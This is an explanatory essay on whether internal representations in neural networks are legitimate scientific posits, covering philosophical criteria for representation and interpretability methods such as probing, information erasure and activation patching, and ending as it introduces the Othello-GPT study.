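# Are internal representations in deep neural networks legitimate scientific posits?

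## What is an internal representation, and when is it good science to posit one?

An internal representation is a state inside a system that stands for something and guides the system's behaviour by doing so. Psychologists use such states to explain much of human and animal behaviour. They might say, for example, that a rat takes the correct turn in a maze because a pattern of activity in its brain stands for the maze's layout. Interpretability researchers, who study how artificial neural networks produce their outputs, have borrowed this form of explanation. They say that a network labels a photograph "dog" because states inside it represent fur and a snout, or that a chatbot writes "are" rather than "is" because a state inside it represents the subject of the sentence as plural.

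States of this kind are scientific posits, meaning entities that a science assumes to exist because they help explain and predict phenomena. Scientists have kept some posits, such as genes, and abandoned others, such as the solid spheres that ancient astronomers placed around the Earth. To judge whether to keep representations in neural networks, one needs to know what such a network contains and what a state must do to count as representing something.

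### What a deep neural network is

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. It consists of simple units, or "neurons", arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. A unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the w's are the weights, b is a constant and f is the activation function. A common choice of f replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums alone. The result, a, is the unit's activation. The activations of a layer together form a vector, which serves as input to the next layer. A network is "deep" when several layers lie between its input and its output.

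A layer of 1,000 units produces 1,000 numbers, which together define a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions among those numbers. Researchers often look for meaning along such directions because a single unit may respond to several unrelated things.

Nobody writes the weights by hand. Developers start with random weights and choose a loss function L, which measures how badly the network does on examples of the task. They then apply gradient descent: for every weight, an algorithm calculates how L would change if that weight changed slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers L,

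w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. Over millions or billions of examples, this procedure tunes the network until it does the task well. The weights then normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every new input.

A language model is a network trained to predict text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each possible next token given the tokens so far, P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so it is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. A program produces text by picking a likely token, adding it to the sequence and running the model again. Most language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector and revise that vector layer by layer with information from other tokens. For example,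 the vector for "it" in "The student chose the class because it was easy" can come to carry information about "class". Developers make a chatbot by training the model further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its answers.

The objective that shaped a system does not completely describe what the system does, because two networks could reach the same loss through quite different internal processes. Concluding that a language model only predicts tokens, with nothing more to explain, overlooks this difference and ignores the later rounds of training. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this mistake the redescription fallacy.

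The description of the network so far doesn't mention representation. In principle, a person could calculate the output from the weights and an input by arithmetic alone. The claim that some of the activations stand for things goes beyond this arithmetic, so it needs a justification.

### Vehicles and contents

On a paper map of Toronto, the lines of ink are the vehicle of the representation, the physical thing that does the representing. The layout of the streets is its content, what the vehicle represents. The two have different properties. For example, the ink may be blue where the road is grey. A map that shows a street where there is none misrepresents the city, even if there is nothing physically wrong with the ink.

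The same distinction applies to a single network unit. Suppose a unit in the first layer of an image network takes in a three-by-three patch of pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Its weights are +1 for the left column, 0 for the middle one and −1 for the right one. When the left column is white and the right column is black, the weighted sum of the brightnesses is 3, and so is the activation. On an evenly grey patch or a horizontal edge, the two columns cancel and the activation is 0. The unit's activation is a candidate vehicle, and a vertical edge, light on the left and dark on the right, is its candidate content.

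Interpretability researchers tend to use the word "feature" for two different things. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that it sometimes refers to a component of the model, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. An earlier blog post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects examples from two influential papers. Olah and colleagues (2020) wrote that features "are connected by weights", which can only be true of something inside the network. In the same paper, they described neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which belong to the input. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly used the word for things that a network detects, but occasionally slipped into using it for the detector.

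This confusion matters in practice because the two questions it conflates call for different experiments. The first is what a model represents, such as whether an image classifier represents dogs or just fluffy things. The second is which parts of the model represent it, and whether these vehicles are single units, directions or something else. A researcher might locate a vehicle precisely and still be wrong about what it represents.

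### Three uses of "representation"

The word "representation" itself causes more trouble than "feature", because three research communities use it for three different things.

Machine learning researchers often call any pattern of activation between input and output a representation, which means that every working network has representations by definition. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that practitioners use the term so liberally that it no longer picks out a useful theoretical kind. Williams and colleagues more charitably presume that people call these patterns representations because they assume the patterns encode information in a form the network can use. If so, the loose usage rests on an empirical assumption that researchers have to check.

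Philosophers of science also use "representation" in another sense, often for a whole model, such as a set of equations for the climate, that scientists study to learn about something else. In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval argues that a trained network of generic design usually does not represent its target in this sense, because its users read off the prediction without interpreting parts of the network as standing for parts of the target. He considers networks whose architecture builds in knowledge of the target better candidates. He adds that experiments on a network's internal states do not settle whether the network represents its target, since they mainly explain the network rather than the phenomenon it predicts. Even a network that is useless to scientists as a model of anything could still contain states that represent things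 for its own processing.

In cognitive science, an internal representation is a state inside a system that stands for something and guides what the system does. The dispute over whether neural networks contain legitimate representations is about this sense of the term. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, uses it to define representational interpretability, a research programme that aims to understand the internal representations an AI system is using. He sets aside the usage on which any internal pattern of activity counts as a representation. On his definition, representations are internal entities, such as symbols or patterns of activity, that stand for other entities. For example, a pattern in a network might represent Paris, cats or happiness. Chalmers distinguishes this programme from algorithmic interpretability, which looks for the procedures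 that a network carries out.

He also thinks a list of active concepts would leave out too much. A system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active might represent *Kill humans* or *Don't kill humans*. The list also wouldn't show whether the system treats what it represents as a goal or as a fact. The claim that a network "has representations" can therefore be modest or very ambitious, and evidence for the modest version is not enough to establish the ambitious one.

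### Why cognitive science posits representations

Organisms can do a great deal without representations. A reflex links a stimulus directly to a response, and other behaviour relies on perception continuously correcting action. Yetman argues that an organism needs representations when neither of these is enough, and it has to gather information about its surroundings, form internal stand-ins for them and process those stand-ins over time to decide what to do.

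One reason to posit such stand-ins is to explain behaviour towards things that are absent. A person in another city can plan a walk through Toronto. The streets are not there to guide the planning, so something that stands in for them must guide it. A language model without cameras or other sensors is almost always in this position, since it receives text and never the things the text describes.

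Flexible behaviour gives another reason to posit representations. Yetman borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which a squirrel reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. An explanation in terms of nerve cells and muscles would be quite different for each set of conditions. If we instead suppose that the squirrel represents where the feeder is and has the goal of getting there, one explanation covers all the cases. It also gives us reason to expect that the squirrel will manage under conditions nobody has yet tried. This claim about explanatory power can fail, because if the squirrel were lost as soon as someone moved a branch, there would be little flexible behaviour for the representation to explain.

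We still need to explain what makes a state stand for one thing and not another. Philosophers who want to explain this in the terms of natural science disagree about the details, but Millière and Buckner set out two requirements that their theories share. The state must carry information about the thing it represents, typically because that thing reliably causes the state, and the system must use that information to guide its processing and behaviour.

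These two conditions alone don't explain how a representation could be wrong. Suppose that flies usually cause a certain state in a frog's brain, but bees sometimes cause it too. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. The usual remedy is to say that the state represents flies because its function is to carry information about flies, so when a bee causes it, it misrepresents the bee as a fly. Teleosemantics, the family of theories that develops this idea, usually derives the function from a history of selection, by evolution or by learning. The common core, then, is a causal and informational relation to the world, together with the function of carrying that information.

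### Ramsey's job description challenge

William Ramsey doubts that this is enough. In the mid-1980s he was a graduate student in San Diego, where researchers in a movement called connectionism were developing early neural network models of the mind. He kept asking how exactly the nodes and connections served as representations. He recalls that people usually shrugged and asked what else the nodes and connections could be doing.

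Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, turned that question into what he calls the job description challenge. Anyone who says that a state is a representation must explain how it serves as one in the system, by naming something it does as a representation beyond what it would do as a mere link in a causal chain. A theory of content does not meet the challenge, because it assumes that the state represents something and explains why it represents, for example, flies and not bees.

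The challenge applies to the edge-detecting unit. A pattern of light and dark raises the unit's activation, which then changes the sums in the next layer. That account seems complete without the word "represents". Ramsey calls such states receptors. He argues that they are better described as relay circuits or causal mediators, and that we could drop all talk of the information they carry without losing any explanation. He makes the same objection to the philosopher Fred Dretske's more refined theory, which he regards as the best defence of receptors as representations.

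Ramsey accepts some notions of representation. He compares imaginary cars that have to get round an S-shaped bend. In one car, a rod that gets pushed inwards turns the steering wheel the opposite way. In another, a rudder moves along a groove, and the front wheels take the rudder's direction. The rod is a relay. The groove works because its shape matches the shape of the bend, so it does what a map does, and an explanation of why the car stays on the track has to include that match. Ramsey thinks that older theories that treat thinking as the manipulation of symbols often meet the challenge, because their symbols serve as parts of an internal model, and that connectionist theories generally fail it.

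Ramsey suspects that connectionists kept the word "representation" out of habit. His book's opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, compares this with the history of the celestial spheres. In Ptolemy's astronomy, a solid sphere held the stars in their relative positions while they circled the Earth. In Copernicus's, the Earth spun and the stars could stand still, so nothing had to hold them, yet he and others kept the spheres. Ramsey also asks readers to try to describe a mechanism for some mental capacity without using representations. The mechanism will need internal states that respond to particular inputs. On a popular understanding of "representation", those states already represent the inputs, so a purely mechanical theory of the mind becomes almost inconceivable, and the claim that the mind uses representations is no longer a hypothesis because it has no conceivable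 alternative.

Ramsey makes the complaint more sharply in *Must cognition be representational?* (2015). He blames the custom of defining cognition by representation, which gives anyone with a new model a motive to find representations in it. The representational theory of mind, he says, is turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind", which he calls "an utterly vacuous outlook". He proposes treating representation as a substantial claim that might be rejected in favor of a rival account.

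This seems right as a criticism of loose usage in machine learning, but it does not show that networks lack representations. Ramsey's argument is about the role theorists assigned to the states in their models, and he treats whether the brain uses representations as an open empirical question. The same question is open for any given network. A state that looks like a relay when studied alone might belong to a structure that works like the groove.

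How strict the challenge should be is also debatable. Chalmers finds it plausible that even a thermostat represents the temperature, but by Ramsey's standard a thermostat looks like a clear case of a relay. Ward (2026) proposes that a state that directs behaviour, such as a goal, is a representation only if it can help to bring about its outcome through different behaviours. This requirement would exclude a simple switch, and experimenters can look for this flexibility.

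### Tests for a legitimate posit

If Ramsey is right about a theory, its practitioners can, in Sprevak's summary, carry on in roughly the same way without talking about representations. Anyone who wants to keep describing neural networks in terms of representations has to show what would be lost by stopping, and five tests bear on this.

A researcher should be able to detect the state independently of the behaviour it is meant to explain. If the only sign that a language model represents a subject as plural is that it goes on to write a plural verb, then using the representation to explain the verb is circular. The standard independent test is a probe, a small model trained to predict a property of the input from the network's activations. If a probe can distinguish singular from plural subjects in sentences the probe was not trained on, the activations carry that information.

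Intervening on the state should also change the behaviour in a way that fits the supposed content, because a network might carry information it never uses. If experimenters remove only the information about grammatical number, the verbs should stop agreeing with their subjects. Millière and Buckner describe a further check that uses the model's mistakes. Suppose a model wrongly writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and a probe classifies its internal state as plural. If shifting that state towards singular corrects the verb, that is some evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject. A relay that merely passed on a signal would give no grounds for speaking of a mistake. However, diagnosing misrepresentation still requires a theory of what the state is supposed to track.

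A representational explanation should yield predictions or unify cases where its rivals do not. The obvious rivals are that the network has memorised its training examples, and that a description of its weights and activations is already a complete explanation. This test matters most on deflationary accounts, which hold that only usefulness in explanation justifies ascribing content. It is also the closest to Ramsey's own demand, because an explanation that adds nothing to a causal description fails that demand however good the evidence from probes.

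The content of a representation should be reasonably determinate. The edge-detecting unit responds to a difference in brightness between two columns of pixels. In ordinary photographs such differences often mark the boundary of an object, so one could equally say that the unit represents the brightness difference or the boundary. When the edge of a shadow activates the unit, it is correct if it represents a brightness difference but mistaken if it represents an object's boundary. Unless something settles which it represents, nobody can say when the unit errs, and it becomes harder to distinguish representing from merely responding.

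Finally, researchers should have a non-arbitrary way to identify the vehicles. They can divide a layer's activations into units, directions or larger groups in countless ways, and with enough freedom they could find a "representation" of almost anything. Requiring a single correct division would be too strict. Williams and colleagues argue that mechanisms in the life sciences span many levels, none of them privileged, and that researchers should judge a division of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. A more worrying case would be two equally good methods, applied to the same network for the same purpose, that returned different parts with conflicting contents, because researchers would then have no grounds for saying which of them the network uses.

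## What conditions must a network's state meet to count as a representation?

Two philosophers have set out explicit conditions for when a network's state represents something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria and an experiment to test each one. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* accepted her paper, and some interpretability researchers have since adopted the criteria. Yetman gives four conditions that overlap with hers, but disagrees with her on two points. Both lists first require that the state carry information.

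### Measuring information

Harding and Yetman both understand information as mutual information, which is the amount by which learning the value of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an internal state R and a property z of the input, it is

I(R;z) = H(R) − H(R|z)

H(R) is the entropy of R, a measure of how uncertain we are about R before we know z. H(R|z) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know z. If a variable has two possible values with probabilities p and 1 − p, its entropy in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome.

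Suppose z is the property of having a plural subject, and half the sentences in a test set have it. A unit in a language model fires on 90% of the sentences with z and 10% of those without. It therefore fires on half of all the sentences, so H(R) is 1 bit. If we know whether the subject is plural, we can predict whether the unit fires with 90% accuracy, so H(R|z) is only about 0.47 bits. The difference, roughly 0.53 bits, is the information the unit carries about z. A unit that tracked plural subjects perfectly would carry 1 bit, and one that fired at random would carry none.

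Carrying 0.53 bits about the subject's number doesn't make the unit a representation of plural subjects. As Yetman notes, mutual information is symmetric, so the subject's number also carries 0.53 bits about the unit, and nobody thinks the subject of a sentence represents a unit. A second unit that fired on 10% of the plural sentences and 90% of the singular ones would also carry 0.53 bits, so we can't tell from the figure what the firing stands for.

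The calculation also leaves out everything the network does with the unit. Suppose experimenters hold the unit at a constant value, which removes the information, and the network's verbs agree with their subjects exactly as before. Then we have no reason to think the unit represents number for the network, however well it correlates with number. (They should first rule out that some other part of the network took over when they disabled the unit.)

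Mutual information also doesn't distinguish errors from correct responses. If the unit fires on a singular sentence, the mutual information falls, but the measure gives no basis for calling the firing a mistake. The philosopher Fred Dretske used a stricter notion of information, on which a state carries the information that the subject is plural only if the subject is plural. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that representing cannot simply be carrying information in this sense, because then no state could misrepresent.

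### Harding's three criteria

Harding applies her criteria to a pattern of activations, meaning all the activation vectors that one part of a network produces across a task's inputs. The pattern represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the network uses that information to perform the task, and if a vector could in principle misrepresent the property. She presents these criteria as components of many theories of representation and doesn't claim they form a complete theory.

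She tests for information with a probe, whose average loss on new inputs sets a lower limit on the mutual information. In the example, the best possible probe would give a 90% probability of a plural subject when the unit fires and 10% when it doesn't. Its loss would be 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 of the original 1 bit. A cruder probe that gave 70% and 30% would have a loss of 0.64 bits, which would show only that the unit carries at least 0.36 bits. Given enough test data, a poor probe can understate the information but not overstate it.

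To test for use, an experimenter alters the activation vector so that it carries less information about the property, and checks whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows how the later layers extract the property from the vector, since they process many properties at once, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. The alteration should make every successful probe less certain about the property, as long as the probe is a plausible model of what the later layers do. For example, she suggests considering only linear probes that are no larger than necessary. The alteration should also leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. Otherwise, an experimenter who meant to remove only grammatical number might also scramble information about the sentence's structure, see more verb errors, and wrongly conclude that the network uses number.

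Removing information from the state must also make the output worse in the way one would expect. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" and puts 99% of its probability on "is" and 1% on "are". If removing the information about number changes this to 50% each, the model was probably using that information. If the removal instead leads to 99% on "was" and 1% on "were", the predictions may be worse, but the model still puts 99% on a singular verb, so the experimenter has probably disturbed something else, such as information about tense.

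A network's state can carry information about a property without the network clearly using it. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) gave image networks artificial pictures from 18 classes, each of which combined a layout, a shape and a type of outline. Linear probes could read all three from the networks' activations. When they removed the layout information, the layout probe failed and the other two mostly kept working. However, the classifier that named the pictures still got the layout right far more often than chance. Lovering and Pavlick could not tell whether the classifier relied on information that the probes had not found or the removal was incomplete, and noted that newer removal methods might give a different result.

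To test for misrepresentation, Harding proposes the kind of check that Millière and Buckner describe, in which the experimenter corrects the state and sees whether the output improves. Suppose that BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher shifts the activation vector towards one that the probes classify as "noun", again leaving other properties alone. If BERT now gives a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, the original vector misrepresented the word. By contrast, if the activations carried no information about parts of speech, the network would have no representation that could be wrong.

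Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt the same three criteria but test for misrepresentation in the opposite direction. They propose inserting information about a property from one input's activations into another's and checking whether the model becomes more likely to treat the second input as having the property. This would help with a network that rarely makes mistakes, since there may be none to correct. But Harding has a good objection to relying on such swaps. They assume that the network represented the first input correctly, which is part of what the experimenter wants to find out.

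No one can check every possible probe or control for every other property. Harding accepts this and treats her tests as ideals that real experiments approximate. The evidence that a state is a representation therefore comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

### Yetman's four conditions

Yetman's conditions concern a state R of a system S and a feature z, which can be an object or a proposition as well as a property. R represents z if

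- R carries information about z;
- S can exploit that information;
- exploiting it enables S's robust z-related behaviour; and
- R plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour.

Yetman claims that the four together are sufficient and takes no position on whether each is necessary.

A representation stands in for something, and a state unrelated to z could not stand in for z. The information condition therefore requires the state to carry information about z, though any mutual information above zero is enough. The exploitability condition rules out information that the system has no way of using. A map of Toronto carries information about the streets, but that information is not exploitable for an owner who can only use the map to soak up spilled milk.

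Behaviour is robust if it holds up under small changes in conditions, including changes the system never encounters. Yetman includes robustness because representations are meant to explain behaviour like that of the squirrel at the bird feeder. The condition requires only that the information "enables" the behaviour, because someone with a map must also know how to read it to reach their destination.

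Without the role condition, anything that carries information would count as a representation. The map also carries information about the ink its printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink for its owner if nothing the owner does involves ink.

Under these conditions, the unit that fires on plural subjects counts as a representation only if later layers can use it to set the verb's form. The verb must still agree with its subject after changes such as a longer sentence or an unfamiliar noun, and the unit must be one of the causes of that agreement.

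These conditions work well when only one of two properties matters to the behaviour, as with streets and ink. They are less helpful when the two properties usually occur together and either could guide the same behaviour. In English, most plural subjects end in "s", so a unit could meet all four conditions for both "plural subject" and "subject ending in s". An experimenter can still look for a difference by following Harding's requirement to hold other properties fixed, for example by testing the unit on "children" and "bus".

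### Does a state represent only relative to a task?

Harding holds that a state represents a property relative to a task, which she defines as a set of inputs and a measure of how good the outputs are. This follows a theory by Shea, in which representations serve some task or function. Harding stipulates the task so that she can set aside whether a network's states refer to the outside world. Her tests also need a task, because they depend on whether an output has become better or worse.

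Yetman objects that this makes claims about representation too narrow to explain much. If someone has a map of Toronto, that should help explain how they get from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also between any other two points in the city. A claim that holds for only one task can't do this. Yetman therefore ties representation to z-related behaviour in general.

Yetman seems right about what a good explanation should cover, but some relativity to inputs and conditions is hard to avoid. If only 1% of the test sentences had plural subjects, the same unit, with the same firing rates, would carry about 0.025 bits about z instead of 0.53. Any figure for mutual information depends on a set of inputs, and any claim that behaviour is robust depends on a range of conditions. Yetman's account needs both to be specified, even though it does not name a task.

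A reasonable compromise is to name the task when reporting the evidence and to treat the general claim as a hypothesis that needs more tests. For example, researchers who find that a state guides verb agreement could check whether it also guides the choice between "it" and "they". If it does, the state works somewhat like a map, which is useful for many journeys, rather than like directions for only one.

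### Must a representation be able to misrepresent?

Harding includes misrepresentation because she wants representations to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Yetman replies that a representation's accuracy doesn't by itself explain either. A driver with a perfect map who lines up its compass rose backwards will reliably get lost. Another driver, whose map is correct only about the highways, will do fine as long as they stay on them.

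These examples cause some trouble for Harding's test. A driver who always turns the opposite way from what the map indicates would get home using a map with left and right swapped, and would get lost if the map were corrected. Since the correction makes the outcome worse, her test would not count the swapped map as misrepresenting anything. But Harding does allow that a misrepresentation usually, but not always, makes performance worse.

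The examples are much weaker as objections to the criterion itself, which only requires that misrepresentation be possible. We have to describe the driver with the backwards compass as using a correct map wrongly, and the highway map as mostly wrong. Both descriptions assume that maps can misrepresent.

Yetman also argues that knowledge is a representational state that can't misrepresent, since nobody can know something false. But someone who knows that it is raining also believes it, and that belief would have been false if the rain had stopped. So the underlying state can misrepresent, although we wouldn't call it knowledge when it does.

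*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes conditions for when a language model's state counts as a belief, and treats Harding's misrepresentation criterion as redundant for that purpose. By contrast, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) holds that any theory of representation must explain how a state can keep a definite content even in cases of error.

On balance, Harding's criterion seems worth keeping, because calling a state a representation would add little to calling it a cause if the state could never be wrong. The theory that assigns the state its content must meet this criterion, but not every experiment has to. Finding no misrepresentation in a particular network doesn't show that it has no representations, because the network may just be good at its task.

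### Information, usability and use

Many disagreements about whether a network represents something arise because people use "represents" to make stronger or weaker claims. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), a group that includes philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguish three levels at which researchers work. They don't rank the levels, because each suits different research questions.

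At Level 1, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something. This loose sense, common in machine learning, is enough for studying how much of the input a layer preserves or whether separate units vary with separate properties, but it gives no basis for talking about errors. Baker and colleagues describe a person who puts on prism glasses that flip their view and then reaches left for an object on the right. The person's visual system carries as much information as before, so at Level 1 there is no error. Level 1 also doesn't limit a state to one content, so an edge detector represents both the edge in the image and the boundary of the object.

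At Level 2, the information must be useful for the system's goals or in a format the system could use, and researchers often look for both. Signals from the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but a simple linear probe can extract it only after several stages of processing in the brain. The layers of a network might likewise serve to make information usable. Processing can never add information about the input, so each layer can at best preserve what it receives at Level 1, but a later layer can still have usable information at Level 2 that an earlier one lacked.

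A researcher working at Level 2 can say how a system might perform a task, but not that it does so in that way, because the system may not use the information. A failed probe is also inconclusive, since the information may be there in another format. Researchers can talk about errors at this level only if they assume something about goals or formats. For example, if part of the brain responds to faces and also to electrical outlets that look like faces, calling the response to outlets a mistake assumes that this part's job is to detect faces.

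At Level 3, the system must use the state. Neuroscientists have shown that altering activity in brain area MT changes a monkey's judgement of which way a field of dots is moving. Such evidence supports claims about how a system actually works and which state caused a particular error. It can also show that a system misused a good state, as seems to happen with the prism glasses.

However, a state can have an effect even when it is unclear what it represents. Researchers have known for decades that part of a frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and guides the frog's attempts to catch prey, but they still debate whether it represents food or small moving objects. Level 3 also leaves out states that only become useful later. For example, someone might memorise a foreign phrase by its sound and only learn what it means months afterwards.

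Baker and colleagues informally polled visitors to their poster at a 2024 neuroscience conference, asking which level they used when thinking about representations and which they used when publishing. The answers varied widely. Some people used a lower level when publishing than when thinking, and nobody used a higher one. The poll was small and its sample was not representative, but the pattern fits the idea that Level 3 claims are harder to support.

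### What people still disagree about

Two researchers could agree about every result of Lovering and Pavlick's experiment and still disagree about whether the networks represented layout. One could say that they did, because probes found layout in a simple format. The other could say that nobody had shown this, because removing the layout information did not have the expected effect. They would disagree only because the first was using "represent" at Level 2 and the second at Level 3.

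Researchers can also slip from one level to another without noticing. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, finds that people have taken a probe's success as a sign of the quality of a network's representations, or of how readable or extractable their information is. Only readability and extractability are clearly about format, and none of the three shows that the network uses the information.

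Researchers working at the same level can still disagree. At Level 2, they can disagree about what the system's task is and what format it can use. For example, the texture of a maze's walls is irrelevant to a rat if its task is to follow the maze, but matters if its task is to find food and it could climb out. Baker and colleagues say that nothing at Level 2 settles which description is right, and that the resulting claims may be compatible because they answer different questions.

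At Level 3, the main disagreement is about content. Two properties may be so closely correlated in a network's training data that no intervention can change the information about one without changing the information about the other. Harding suggests that in some such cases there may be no fact about which of them the network represents. Someone who thinks content depends on a state's history as well as its present effects could still say there is such a fact.

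People can also disagree about whether use is enough. The edge-detecting unit could pass at all three levels, and Ramsey would still call it a relay. Yetman also requires a representation to enable robust behaviour, and Harding requires that it can be wrong. A single edge detector might do little to meet either requirement.

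## Do networks use the information that can be read out of them?

Researchers can record every activation in a neural network, so they can often show that the network carries some piece of information. Showing that the network uses that information is harder. Probes, the usual tool for finding information, cannot show this, so researchers have turned to experiments in which they change the activations and see what happens to the output.

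### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the fifth layer of a language model carries information about grammatical number. She collects a few thousand sentences and labels each one according to whether its subject is singular or plural. She then runs the sentences through the model, keeping its weights fixed, and saves the fifth layer's activation vector x at the word before the verb. These vectors and labels are the probe's training data. The simplest kind of probe is linear:

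P(plural) = σ(w · x + b)

The vector w contains one weight for each unit in the layer, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b but does not change the model. Finally, the researcher tests the probe on new sentences, preferably with nouns absent from the training set, since otherwise the probe could succeed by learning a list of plural nouns.

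If the probe does much better than guessing, it also gives the researcher a candidate vehicle, because w defines a direction in activation space along which "plural" becomes more probable.

### The probe may do the work itself

The raw pixels of a photograph carry information about whether it shows a dog. A large enough probe could learn to extract that information, but the probe would then be a dog classifier, and its success would not be evidence about any other network. The same problem arises with language models, whose early layers contain the words of the sentence. A powerful probe could itself compute the subject's number from those words.

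Hewitt and Liang proposed an early remedy in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Besides training a probe on the real task, such as identifying each word's part of speech, the researcher trains the same kind of probe on a made-up task. Every word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so "dog" might always be a 7 and "ran" always a 3. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang then compare the two scores:

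selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a large probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy and scores 92% on the control task. Its selectivity is only 5 percentage points, so it may have memorised much of the real task too. A linear probe that scores 96% and 71% on the same tasks has a selectivity of 25 points, which makes it much better evidence about the network even though it is slightly less accurate.

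Hewitt and Liang tested popular probes on ELMo, an early language model, and found that the probes were not selective. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate at identifying parts of speech, but probes on the second layer were substantially more selective, which complicates comparisons between the layers.

### The network may ignore what it carries

A selective probe gives us good reason to think that the information is in the activations in an accessible form. The network might still do nothing with it. A toy network, adapted from one in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), shows how. It has one input x, three hidden units A, B and C, and one output y:

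A = x, B = 0, C = x, y = 2B + C

A probe on unit A would recover x perfectly. But A has no connection to the output, so removing it would not change the network's behavior. Unit B is connected to the output, but it is always 0. The information that affects the output passes through C.

In this case, anyone can see which units matter by reading the equations. In a large network, researchers have to find out by experiment, which they do in two main ways.

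### Removing the information

One approach is to erase the information and see whether the behaviour changes. A common method starts with a linear probe and subtracts from every activation vector its component along the probe's direction w:

x′ = x − ((w · x) / (w · w)) w

The probe now gives the same output for every input. A new probe might still detect the property along another direction, so the researcher trains one, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than chance.

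Elazar and colleagues applied this method to BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2021) and found that how well a probe could read a property did not predict how much BERT's performance depended on it. This is the main empirical reason not to treat a probe's accuracy as a measure of the property's importance to the network.

Erasure can remove too little. This may be why the classifier in Lovering and Pavlick's experiment could still recognise layouts. They reported the results after only the first round of erasure, which removes the most salient direction.

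Researchers often check whether erasure has removed too much by removing the same number of random directions instead. If performance falls just as much, the original result is weak evidence that the network uses the property.

Cleanly erasing a state can show that it matters to the output, but many different contents could explain the same drop in performance. A better test of a particular content is to change the state to a different value and predict exactly what the network will do.

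### Swapping states between runs

In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the network on one input but sets part of the network to the value it would have had on another input. Machine learning researchers often call this activation patching (Geiger, Harding and Icard 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*).

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we suspect that it first adds the first two, stores the result in some group of units, and then adds the third. We run it on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6. If we are right, the units hold 3 in the first run and 9 in the second. We then run 1 + 2 + 3 again, but replace the activations of those units with the ones from 4 + 5 + 6. The network should now output 9 + 3 = 12, which is not the correct answer to either of the original problems.

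An output of 12 would rule out several alternatives. If later layers ignored the units, the output would still be 6, and if the units held the final answer, it would be 15. But we would also get 12 if the units held the sum of the second and third numbers, because 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. To tell these hypotheses apart, we need another source for the replacement, such as 7 + 1 + 0.

| What the units hold | Output of 1 + 2 + 3 after a swap from 4 + 5 + 6 | Output after a swap from 7 + 1 + 0 |
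|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| The first number | 9 | 12 |
| The sum of the first and second numbers | 12 | 11 |
| The sum of the second and third numbers | 12 | 2 |
| The final answer | 15 | 8 |

Researchers therefore use many pairs of inputs and report how often the output matches the prediction. A simple algorithm that correctly predicts the effects of such interventions is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger and colleagues express the requirement as

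τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network, such as copying in the activations from 4 + 5 + 6. The map ω turns i into the matching intervention on the algorithm, which here is "set the partial sum to 9". The map τ translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. The equation requires the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate first and then intervene on the algorithm. How much freedom researchers should have in choosing these maps is a separate problem, because too much makes the test trivial.

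### Othello-GPT

One of the best-known applications of these methods is to a network that learned the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour several times during a game, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show which moves are legal.

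In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Its input was a list of squares, such as "E3, D6", with no board, no rules and nothing to indicate that C4 is next to B4. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on a much smaller set of championship games. They wanted to know whether the network would learn to make legal moves, and did not train it to win.

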